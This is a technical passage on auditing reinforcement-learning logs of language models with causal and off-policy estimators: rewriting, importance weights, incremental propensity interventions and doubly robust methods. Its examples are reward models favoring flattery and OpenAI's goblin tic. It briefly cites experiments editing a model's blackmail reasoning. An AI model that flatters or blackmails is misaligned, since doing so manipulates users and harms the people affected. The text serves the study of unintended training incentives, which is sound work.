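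Length isn't only a mediator. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that incorrect responses were longer than correct ones in all four combinations of model and dataset, but could not establish whether the models wrote more because they recognized harder questions or whether writing more introduced errors. If both happen, adjusting for length can create a bias. Among equally long responses, those without a check must have become long for some other reason, such as a failed attempt, so checking will look better than it is.

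Feng and colleagues suspected that failed attempts caused the apparent harm from long responses. They used a language model to map each response into steps and measured the fraction of steps in branches that were later abandoned. This fraction predicted errors more consistently than length did. To test whether it also caused errors, they took 64 responses to each question and selected the one with the lowest fraction. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, this improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. The team calls the result causal evidence, but any good predictor of correctness would pass this test, whether or not it affected correctness.

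Their editing experiment is more convincing. They took incorrect responses, removed a failed branch, and let the model continue from the shortened text. Compared with leaving the last failed branch in, removing it raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT oss 120B. Since every response had ended in a wrong answer, the removed branches may have been unusually harmful, and the effect on a typical response could be smaller.

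### Traits that always occur together

If every flattering response also uses exclamation marks, the auditor cannot tell from the logs which of the two the grader rewards. Collecting more rollouts from the same policy does not help. The auditor would need flattering responses without exclamation marks, or non-flattering ones with them.

Adjusting for the entire text, using an *embedding* (a list of numbers that summarizes it), fails to control for accompanying traits because the text also determines whether the behavior is present. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that the probability of a trait given the full text is always 0 or 1, so there is no overlap.

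*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) bounds how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the behavior from the embedding. For any α below one half, at most a share R/α of responses can have propensities between α and 1 − α. For example, if a classifier can identify the behavior with 1% error, at most 10% of responses have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. An embedding detailed enough to identify the behavior is therefore a poor choice for adjustment, because it leaves little overlap.

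Their solution is to remove the words that define the trait before computing the embedding. In a product review, this means masking "loved" or "hated" but keeping "book" or "movie", which may affect sales independently. Erasing everything that predicts the trait would remove too much, including the confounders, which also predict it. Masking should work best for behaviors that a list of words defines, such as mentioning goblins, and less well for flattery, which has no such list. Even with a list, the surrounding text can reveal the label, for instance if the response goes on to describe the goblin's cave.

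### Rewriting a response to change one trait

An auditor can also create the missing comparison by asking a language model to rewrite a response with one trait changed, then scoring both versions with the original grader. But the rewriter changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, even when told to change only the target trait.

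In one example, a movie review that began with a vowel and contained many typos received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

RATE removes this error by rewriting twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites lacked typos, so the difference between them gave the right answer, zero. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y with the trait and Re(y, 0) a rewrite without it. The estimated effect for a response that has the trait is

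r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)),

and for a response that lacks it,

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The method averages these differences over many responses. Reber and colleagues prove that it is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change and add to the reward separately from the trait. The first condition fails if, for example, the rewriter adds useful detail whenever it adds flattery and cuts detail whenever it removes flattery.

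To test RATE, the team took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. The true effect of the opening letter should have stayed near zero. RATE's estimate did, while estimates from a simple comparison of averages and from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong. On several leading reward models, RATE also found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did, so some of the apparent preference for long responses may come from the data used to measure it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, which makes the procedure affordable at moderate scale.

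Even plausible explanations often fail such tests. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of responses and suggest why a reward model preferred one. They then added each suggested trait to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the suggestions moved the reward in the expected direction both times. Requiring both results guards against a rewriter that improves whatever it edits, because its edits would raise the score even when it removed the trait.

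Rewriting works well for graders that judge the text itself, but it misses effects that work through the model's own reasoning. If a check in the middle of a solution leads the model to correct its answer, deleting the check from the finished response leaves the correct answer in place, so a program that grades only the answer will give the same reward. To measure the full effect, the auditor has to restart the model from just before the check and have it continue without it.

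The new text should also be plausible as the model's own writing. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail reasoning, the model's later decisions changed relatively little. Sentences with similar meanings sampled from the model had much larger effects. An edit can therefore make a behavior look unimportant when the inserted text had little effect only because it didn't fit.

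### OpenAI's goblin audit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes an audit that compared the model's natural outputs during RL. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

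The mentions were concentrated in one optional personality, called Nerdy, whose system prompt (text that comes before the conversation) included instructions to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This difference alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because the prompt encouraged playfulness and people who chose Nerdy may have asked about different things.

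OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the simplest confounder, the task itself, since a fantasy story is never compared with an answer to a tax question. If the reward were unrelated to the creature words, about half the datasets should show a positive difference by chance. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. With 21 datasets, 16 or more would be positive by chance about 1.3% of the time. However, this calculation treats the datasets as independent, and OpenAI singled out this reward after looking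 at several, so it understates the probability of a chance result.

The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the effect, because a dataset counts as positive whether the average difference is tiny or large. Calculating the covariance score would also require knowing how often the words appear and the advantages the trainer used.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the word "goblin". Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. OpenAI writes that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but the comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image, and rewriting twice to cancel the side effects of rewriting, would have tested the claim directly. Whether or not the word caused the higher scores, outputs with goblins tended to score higher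 on this reward, so the reward would have reinforced the word unless other parts of the advantage outweighed it.

The habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. When OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each. The absolute increases could still have been very different, since growth from 2% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% without it are both doublings. If training raised a rare word's logit by about the same amount in both conditions, as it might because they share the same weights, the word's frequency would grow by about the same proportion in each.

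Later experiments confirm that behaviors can spread this way, though how far they spread varies greatly. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small models on written examples of four behaviors, including mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. Goblin mentions learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under some other prompts mostly did not spread. Behaviors tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. These 120 models learned by imitating examples rather than from rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about what the Nerdy reward did.

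OpenAI says the habit could also have spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Developers reuse model outputs as examples for this training, which can make a tic more common before RL begins again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so its figures don't show how much of the spread came from shared weights and how much from reused outputs.

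## Importance weights

Few developers would pay to repeat a training run without a suspect reward. An auditor can instead use the existing rollouts to estimate how much reward the recorded policy would have earned if it had mentioned goblins half as often. To do this, the auditor gives less weight to rollouts that mention goblins and more weight to the others. This method, called *importance sampling*, is the basic tool of off-policy estimation.

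### From an expectation to a weighted average

Let π₀ be the logging policy, which wrote the recorded rollouts, and π₁ the target policy, whose average reward the auditor wants to know. On a prompt x, that average is by definition

V = Σ π₁(y | x) · r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged:

V = Σ π₀(y | x) · [π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · r(x, y) = E₀[w · r].

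The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w, and E₀ is an average over the logging policy's responses. With n recorded rollouts, the estimate is the average of wᵢ · rᵢ. A response that the target policy gives twice as often as the logging policy has a weight of 2.

The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy can produce every response that the target policy gives. Otherwise, the estimate omits the reward that the target policy would earn from the responses the logging policy can't produce, as Saito and Joachims (2022) show in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*. If those responses make up a tenth of the target policy's responses and all of them are correct, the estimated success rate is too low by 0.1.

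The variance of the estimate, as Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give it, is

(E₁[w · r²] − V²) / n,

where E₁ is an average over the target policy's responses. It is large when the target policy often gives rewarded responses that the logging policy rarely gives.

An agent's episode can earn rewards at several steps, and its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. The whole-trajectory form multiplies every reward by the full product. But an action can't affect a reward that came before it, so the per-step form multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it was earned. Suppose an episode has ten steps with independent ratios, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. The weight on a reward at the first step has a mean square of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, in the whole-trajectory form and 1.1 in the per-step form.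 The two forms are identical when the only reward comes at the end, as it does for most mathematics and coding problems.

*From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2020) shows that the standard policy gradient is the derivative of the per-step importance-sampling estimate. A policy-gradient update therefore already uses importance weighting, for a target policy infinitesimally different from the current one.

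The third form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This *self-normalized* estimate always lies between the lowest and highest observed rewards. The ordinary estimate can fall outside that range. For example, if one of ten rollouts is correct and has a weight of 30, it gives a success rate of 3. Adding a constant to every reward raises the self-normalized estimate by exactly that constant, but raises the ordinary estimate by the constant times the average weight.

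Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias. With a single rollout, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that rollout's reward, which reflects the logging policy. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) explain in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate's expected value moves from the logging policy's average toward the target policy's as rollouts accumulate. They accept this bias because the total error, variance plus squared bias, is often smaller than it would be without the division.

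| Form | Estimate | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | Σ wᵢrᵢ / n | None, if the logging policy covers the target | Grows with the spread of the full product of ratios |
| Per step | Each reward weighted by the ratios up to its step, then averaged over rollouts | None, on the same condition | Usually lower if rewards arrive early, identical if the only reward is at the end |
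| Self-normalized | Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ | Shrinks in proportion to 1/n | Often lower than the whole-trajectory form, but not always |

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights waste data, because a few rollouts then determine most of the estimate. The effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on this loss. Suppose every reward has the same variance v, whatever its weight. The self-normalized estimate then has variance v · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of m rollouts from the target policy has variance v/m. The two are equal when

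m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

and this m is the ESS. Four rollouts with equal weights have an ESS of 4. If one of them has a weight of 7 and the others have weights of 1, the ESS is 100/52, or about 1.9. In large samples the ESS is close to n/(1 + Var(w)). Since weights average 1, its share of the total is 1/E₀[w²].

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) derives the effective sample size formula in full and lists its limitations. The formula doesn't include the rewards, so it gives the same value for every quantity being estimated, even though the same weights can be adequate for one and useless for another. That value can never fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. It also can't exceed n, although a well-chosen logging policy can sometimes give a more precise estimate than sampling from the target policy.

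### Why replacing the whole policy is hard

The weight of a written response is the product of its token ratios, so small differences multiply. Suppose each token's log-ratio is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A token with a probability of 50% under the logging policy would then typically have one of about 45% or 55% under the target. Over T tokens, the log-weight has a variance of 0.01T. Because the weights average 1, the formula for a log-normal variable gives

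E₀[w²] = exp(0.01T).

The effective sample size (ESS) is 37% of the number of rollouts at 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it is exp(−10), or about 0.0045%, which leaves 4.5 effective rollouts out of 100,000. Real token ratios aren't independent, but *VESPO* (2026) describes the same exponential growth of variance with response length.

A common remedy is to replace the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. This controls the variance but changes the quantity being estimated. If every ratio is 1.01, a response of 100 tokens has a true weight of 2.7 and one of 1,000 tokens has a true weight of about 21,000, yet both have a geometric mean of 1.01.

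Even neighboring checkpoints can differ too much for importance weighting. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with rollouts up to ten steps old. They capped each response's weight at 8, but the ESS share still fell and then collapsed, and accuracy dropped sharply. The mismatch between sampler and trainer described earlier can increase the difference further.

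The ESS overstates the problem in one respect. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under fairly general conditions, the number of rollouts needed is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-weight over the target policy's responses. In the example, KL is 5 at 1,000 tokens, so about 150 rollouts might be enough, although the spread of the log-weights makes this uncertain by a factor of 20 or more in either direction. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two measures differ because the ESS depends on squared weights, which a few enormous values can dominate, while KL averages the logarithms of the weights. The difference hardly matters for long reasoning, because KL is 50 at 10,000 tokens and the number of rollouts needed is then roughly exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹.

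The standard error computed from the log may be small even when the estimate is far off. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated this by using tosses of a fair coin to estimate an average over 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The standard error stayed fairly small while the actual error was large, because the rare sequences with huge weights had not yet appeared. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, with 1% as a possible threshold.

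They also construct a case in which this check fails. Suppose the logging policy gives a million responses equally often, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A log of 1,000 rollouts will almost certainly not contain that one response, so every observed weight will be about 0.5, which gives a perfect ESS. An auditor with exact probabilities can still notice that the weights average 0.5 when they should average 1.

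### Weights for one behavior

For an audit of flattery, the logging policy with only its rate of flattery changed is a more useful target than a wholly different policy. On each prompt x, this target flatters with probability q instead of p(x) and keeps the original proportions among responses with the same label. The weight is q/p(x) for responses with flattery and (1 − q)/(1 − p(x)) for responses without it. The token probabilities cancel, so the length of a response doesn't affect its weight.

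A policy that never shows the behavior has q = 0, so the weight is 1/(1 − p(x)) on responses without the behavior and 0 on the rest. If the behavior's rate is 30%, responses without it have a weight of 1.43 and the ESS share is 70%, which is the share of rollouts the auditor keeps.

A milder change is to double the odds of the behavior. A rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and doubling them to 6 to 7 gives a rate of 46%. The weights are 0.4615/0.3 = 1.54 for rollouts with the behavior and 0.5385/0.7 = 0.77 for those without it. Their mean square is 0.3 × 1.54² + 0.7 × 0.77² ≈ 1.12, so the ESS share is about 89%. For 100,000 rollouts, the ESS is about 89,000, compared with 4.5 in the whole-policy example.

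Statisticians call the weights in the first case *inverse-propensity weights*, because each is the inverse of the probability of the response's label. They keep every prompt's share of the average the same. In the earlier example, where the behavior added ten points to the success rate, 20% of responses to easy prompts and 80% of responses to hard prompts lacked the behavior. Those responses get weights of 5 and 1.25, so each kind of prompt again makes up half the total. The estimated success rate without the behavior is 60%, the average of 85% on easy prompts and 35% on hard ones, whereas the unweighted rate is 45%.

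The second case is an *incremental propensity score intervention*, which Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposed for studies where some people have almost no chance of receiving a treatment. The intervention multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. The new rate and the weight are

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p) and w = (δb + 1 − b) / (δp + 1 − p).

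With δ = 1.5, a rate of 50% becomes 60% and a rate of 5% becomes 7.3%. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 don't change, so the method doesn't need the overlap condition. When δ is greater than 1, all weights lie between 1/δ and δ. Where overlap holds, letting δ approach zero gives the policy that never shows the behavior.

Like the training update derived earlier, this change is what *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) calls an exponential tilt, with exponent b · log δ instead of ηA. A small increase h in the log-odds of the behavior therefore changes the expected reward by about h · Cov(b, r). If the advantage is the reward minus one baseline per prompt, this covariance is the covariance score. So on a given prompt, the reward reinforces a behavior exactly when slightly raising its rate in this way would raise the expected reward.

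In the earlier 30% example, doubling the odds raises the expected reward from 0.590 to 0.638, while the covariance formula predicts 0.634.

Saito and Joachims study the general version of these weights, for any feature of an action. They were motivated by large action sets. In one experiment, the error of full weights grew more than 300-fold as the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000. Feature-level weights never have a higher variance than full ones, but they can be biased if an action also affects the reward in ways the feature doesn't capture. The bias depends on differences between the full weights of actions that share a feature. These differences are zero for a target defined by changing only the behavior rate, so there is no bias, but they are usually not zero for a real later checkpoint. For example, if the model has become both less flattering and better at algebra, weights based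 on flattery capture only the first change.

### Pooling rollouts from many checkpoints

A run may show each prompt to only a few checkpoints, so an auditor will often want to combine data from different checkpoints. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways to do this. Naive weights divide the target policy's probability of a response by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Balanced weights instead divide by the average probability across all the logging policies, weighted by how much data each supplied.

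Agarwal and colleagues give an example with one rollout from a policy similar to the target and one from a very different policy. With naive weights, the variance of the estimate is 64.27, and discarding the second rollout reduces it to 4.27. With balanced weights on both rollouts, the variance is about 12.4. Agarwal and colleagues prove that balanced weights never give a higher variance than naive ones, but even with balanced weights, discarding data from a very different policy can lower the variance.

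The proof for balanced weights assumes that the logging policies are fixed in advance, but in a training run, earlier rollouts affect later checkpoints. Naive weights remain unbiased because each checkpoint is fixed by the time it generates its responses. Balanced weights lose this guarantee because they average over all checkpoints, including later ones that depend on the rollout being weighted. They also require computing the probability of every response under every checkpoint, which takes far more compute.

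Pooling rollouts across checkpoints to study a single behavior creates a different problem, because the model's skill changes during the run. Suppose an early checkpoint flatters in 10% of responses and succeeds 40% of the time, while a late one flatters in 50% and succeeds 80% of the time. Flattery has no effect on success at either checkpoint. If both supply equal numbers of rollouts, flattering responses succeed 73% of the time and the others 54%. The checkpoint is a confounder, just as prompt difficulty was. The auditor should therefore compute p(x) separately for each checkpoint and use it to weight that checkpoint's rollouts before averaging.

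### What the run would have logged with the behavior rarer

With those weights, an auditor can estimate the average reward each checkpoint would have received if the behavior had been rarer. In the 30% example, halving the odds of the behavior lowers its rate to 17.6% and the average reward from 0.59 to 0.55. The same weights apply to every reward column, so the auditor can see whether the drop comes from the correctness grader or from a style bonus. In OpenAI's case, it would have been natural to compare the Nerdy reward with all the others.

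This estimate describes each checkpoint as it was. If the behavior had been rarer, the updates and every later checkpoint would have been different. The estimate also has the problem of accompanying traits, because the weights change how often those traits appear.

### Estimating the behavior rate

These weights require an estimate of p(x). The simplest estimate is the share of a prompt's responses that show the behavior, but it is noisy because groups are small. With eight responses and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, and about 6% of groups contain no response with the behavior. At a true rate of 90%, all eight responses show the behavior in 43% of groups. Those groups contain no evidence about responses without the behavior, and dropping them shifts the estimate toward prompts where the behavior is rarer.

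If the checkpoint still exists, the auditor can sample more responses with the original settings. A hundred new responses bring the standard error of a 30% behavior rate below five percentage points. The new responses need behavior labels but no rewards, which helps when grading is expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that this is usually the case with language models, because generating text is cheap but expert judgments are not. If the original grader is a program that still runs, the auditor can also score the new responses and may not need weights.

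Another option is to fit a classifier that predicts the rate from the prompt and checkpoint, so that each estimate also uses data from similar prompts. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does something similar for tool use and conversational style in a deployed health coach. The predicted probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average for style and 16 for tool use. Such errors matter most when the rate p is near 0 or 1, because the weight divides by p or 1 − p. For example, mistaking a rate of 95% for 90% halves the weight 1/(1 − p).

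Extreme rates cause trouble even when the auditor knows them exactly.

| Behavior rate | Weight on other responses if the behavior never occurs | ESS share | Rate after halving the odds | Largest weight | ESS share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 99% | 0.5% | 1.01 | 99.8% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 70% | 17.6% | 1.18 | 93% |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 81.8% | 1.82 | 93% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% | 98.0% | 1.98 | 99% |

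Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, argue that the high variance in such cases is an appropriate signal, because the data contain little information about a world in which nobody receives a nearly universal treatment. A regression can hide this uncertainty by extrapolating, which reduces variance but adds bias. Excluding prompts with extreme rates also makes the estimates more stable, but they then apply only to the remaining prompts.

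Halving the odds avoids large weights, but the high ESS shares in the last column can be misleading. When 99% of responses show the behavior, halving the odds lowers that rate by only one point, so the average reward barely changes. The auditor can estimate that average precisely, but evidence about the reward gap still comes from the 1% of responses that lack the behavior. Elvira and colleagues identified the general weakness, which is that the ESS formula doesn't depend on the quantity the auditor wants to estimate.

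### Logged human feedback

The same methods can reuse human judgments, which cost more to replace than a program's scores. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) estimate how often people would agree with a new model's first choice. Their data are lists of responses that an old model generated and ranked, and that people then reranked by preference. The basic method weights each list by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

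The team reduces the variance by ignoring the order in which the model listed the responses, assuming that order doesn't affect people's preferences. Seven responses can be listed in 5,040 orders, all of which contain the same set. If the list contains every possible response, both models produce the same set and all the weights equal 1. In simulations with seven possible responses, weights for ordered lists performed worst when the list contained all seven, while weights for sets performed well. Real models have far more than seven possible responses, so they propose keeping only the most frequent ones and rescaling their probabilities.

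Older logs may lack the old model's probabilities. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need them, because estimating them afterwards takes a lot of compute and can introduce errors.

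## Doubly robust estimates

Importance weighting gives a biased estimate if the auditor has the behavior rates wrong. Predicting the reward from the prompt and the behavior avoids the weights, but the predictions have to be right. A doubly robust estimator combines weights and predictions, and in large samples it is correct if either the rates or the predictions are correct.

### Prediction alone and weighting alone

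An *outcome model* m(x, b) is fitted to predict the average reward on prompt x for responses with the behavior (b = 1) or without it (b = 0). It could be a regression that uses the prompt's subject, an embedding of the prompt's text, and the checkpoint number. It should leave out mediators such as response length. To estimate the behavior's effect, the auditor computes m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) for each rollout's prompt and averages the differences.

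This average is stable because no rollout carries a large weight, but any systematic error in the model biases it. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, the behavior raises the success rate by 0.10 on both. A model that ignores difficulty predicts a success rate of 0.85 with the behavior and 0.45 without it, which gives an estimated effect of 0.40. More rollouts would make the auditor more confident in this estimate without correcting it. Jiang and Li (2016) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the data generally can't reveal how far the best model of a given type is from the truth, so an auditor can't easily estimate this bias.

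Weighting with exact behavior rates is unbiased but noisy. In the example, responses that show the behavior on hard prompts have a weight of 5, as do responses that lack it on easy prompts. With 10,000 independent rollouts, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.020, a fifth of the effect. If the auditor wrongly sets the rate to 50% on every prompt, all the weights are equal and the estimate is again 0.40.

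### Correcting the predictions with weighted residuals

Survey statisticians met the same problem when some people didn't answer. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace the solution to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who in 1976 predicted everyone's answer with a regression and then used the people who had answered to estimate the average error of the predictions. In an audit, the missing answer is the reward a response would have earned with the behavior switched. The resulting formula, *augmented inverse-propensity weighting*, is

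τ̂ = average of [ m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + b · (r − m(x, 1)) / p̂(x) − (1 − b) · (r − m(x, 0)) / (1 − p̂(x)) ],

where p̂(x) is the auditor's estimate of the behavior rate. The difference m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) is the predicted effect. The next term applies only to rollouts with the behavior. It takes the *residual*, the actual reward minus the predicted one, and divides by p̂(x) so that these rollouts stand in for all responses to the prompt. The last term does the same for rollouts without the behavior.

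| Outcome model | Behavior rates | Predicted effect | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores difficulty | Correct | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Correct | 50% on every prompt | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ignores difficulty | 50% on every prompt | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

When the rates are correct, the residuals offset the errors in the predictions. Responses with the behavior succeed 95% of the time on easy prompts and 45% on hard ones. The model predicts 0.85 for both, so the residuals average +0.10 and −0.40. Weighted to represent both kinds of prompt equally, they average −0.15, which lowers the prediction to the true 0.70. For responses without the behavior, the residuals average +0.40 and −0.10, which raises the prediction from 0.45 to the true 0.60.

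If the outcome model is correct, the residuals average zero on each kind of prompt, so the auditor's weights don't matter. If the outcome model and the weights are both wrong, the rollouts with the behavior come mostly from easy prompts, and equal weights don't correct for this. Their residuals of +0.10 and −0.40 occur in a ratio of four to one, so they cancel and the estimate stays at the naive 0.40.

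A short calculation gives the bias in general. On one prompt, let μ be the true average reward with the behavior, m its prediction, p the true behavior rate and p̂ the auditor's figure. A share p of the responses show the behavior, and their residuals average μ − m, so the expected estimate is m + (p/p̂)(μ − m). Subtracting μ leaves a bias of

(m − μ) · (1 − p/p̂).

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the error in the prediction times the relative error in the weight, so it is zero if either error is zero. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) prove in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* that the bias has the same product form for any target policy that the logs cover. Combining the two methods also helps when both models are only roughly right. Suppose the auditor's predictions are halfway between the pooled averages and the truth, and the estimated rates are 65% and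 35% instead of 80% and 20%. Either method alone would then be off by about 0.15, and the combination by about 0.10.

For weights on whole responses, the sampler's recorded probabilities are exact, so the estimate is unbiased even if the outcome model is wrong, and the outcome model only helps reduce variance. Weights on behaviors use rates that are always estimated, so the auditor depends more on the outcome model unless fresh samples have made those rates precise.

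The gain in precision can be modest. With 10,000 rollouts and correct rates, a correct outcome model reduces the standard error in the example from 0.020 to 0.011, and the model that ignores difficulty reduces it to 0.014. Self-normalized weights give 0.012 without an outcome model, so a poor outcome model can be worse than none.

### The covariance score without weights

An auditor who wants to know how strongly training pushed on a behavior, and not what the behavior did to the reward, can avoid dividing by small rates. Let â(x) be a prediction of the average advantage on a prompt. The average of

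(b − p̂(x)) · (A − â(x))

equals the covariance score plus the error in p̂ times the error in â. It therefore has the same double protection, and no rollout gets a large weight. In the example, with the reward in place of the advantage, the true score is 0.016. If the auditor uses a rate of 50% and an average reward of 0.65 on every prompt, each kind of prompt adds 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084 and the result is 0.10, the misleading pooled covariance. Getting either figure right for each kind of prompt restores 0.016. GRPO's advantages already sum to zero within each complete group, so an error in p̂(x) that is the same for the whole group cancels.

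### Cross-fitting

A flexible outcome model can make the correction ineffective by memorizing the log. Suppose the model reproduces every recorded reward exactly but uses the pooled averages of 0.85 and 0.45 to predict the reward each response would have earned with the behavior switched. All the residuals are then zero, and the estimate in the example is 0.40 even though the behavior rates are correct.

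The remedy is *cross-fitting*. The auditor divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the outcome model and the behavior rates on four of them, and computes the formula on the fifth. The auditor repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the results. Jiang and Li cross-fit the outcome model and show that the estimate stays unbiased when the weights are exact, while every episode still contributes to the average.

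For RL logs, all responses to a prompt should go in the same part, including those from repeats of the prompt later in the run. Otherwise the model can learn a prompt's pass rate from some of its responses and apply it to the others, and errors in that rate would link terms that should be separate. But the auditor must then predict the behavior rate for prompts the rate model has never seen. Fresh samples from the checkpoint avoid this problem because they are independent of the logged rewards.

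### Confidence intervals when rollouts share a prompt

Jiang and Li assume that episodes are independent when they compute confidence intervals. A GRPO log violates this assumption if the auditor wants conclusions about prompts in general, because all the responses in a group share a prompt, and the behavior may help on some prompts and hurt on others. Sixteen responses to one prompt then provide less information than one response to each of sixteen prompts.

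The solution is to treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. The auditor computes the bracketed expression in the formula for each rollout, then averages these values within each prompt. With J prompts that each have the same number of rollouts, the standard error is the standard deviation of the J prompt averages divided by √J, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

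Suppose the log has 1,000 prompts with 16 responses each, the models and noise are as in the example with a correct outcome model, and the effect of the behavior varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Treating the 16,000 rollouts as independent gives an interval of ±0.017, while the correct interval, computed from the prompt averages, is ±0.025. More responses to the same prompts would narrow the correct interval only to about ±0.019, because the variation between prompts would remain.

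This interval treats the run's checkpoints as fixed. A run with different random seeds would produce different checkpoints, where the behavior's effect might differ.

### Episodes with many steps

An agent's episode involves a series of decisions, and Jiang and Li extend the formula to this case by working backward from the end. Let sₜ be everything in the episode before step t, aₜ the action at that step and rₜ its reward. Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) is the predicted total reward from that step on if the target policy takes over after the action, and v̂(sₜ) is the average of Q̂ over the actions the target policy might choose. With ρₜ as the ratio of the target policy's probability of the action to the logging policy's, the estimate is

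Vₜ = v̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

starting from zero after the last step. Each step thus repeats the one-step formula, with the corrected estimate for the rest of the episode as part of the reward. If Q̂ and v̂ are zero everywhere, what remains is per-step importance sampling.

To audit a behavior such as checking work, an auditor could treat "check" and "don't check" as the actions at each step. The state would include the text so far, so an early mistake that makes both checking and failure more likely would no longer distort the comparison between the two actions.

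Jiang and Li tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They recorded 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps with random actions, and used them to estimate the value of four better policies. They fitted the predictions on part of the data and applied the doubly robust formula to the rest. With a suitable split, the doubly robust estimate had a lower error for all four policies than ordinary or self-normalized importance sampling, which used all the data. It usually had a lower error than importance sampling even when a constant guess replaced the fitted predictions.

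They also prove that when the state is the entire history, as it is for text, and the auditor makes no further assumptions, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with exact predictions. For a plain response scored by a deterministic program, the only variance left at this lower bound comes from differences between prompts. For an agent whose tools return unpredictable results, the variance in those results also counts, multiplied by the squared weights. Exact predictions can't be obtained, since they would require knowing how likely every partial solution is to succeed.

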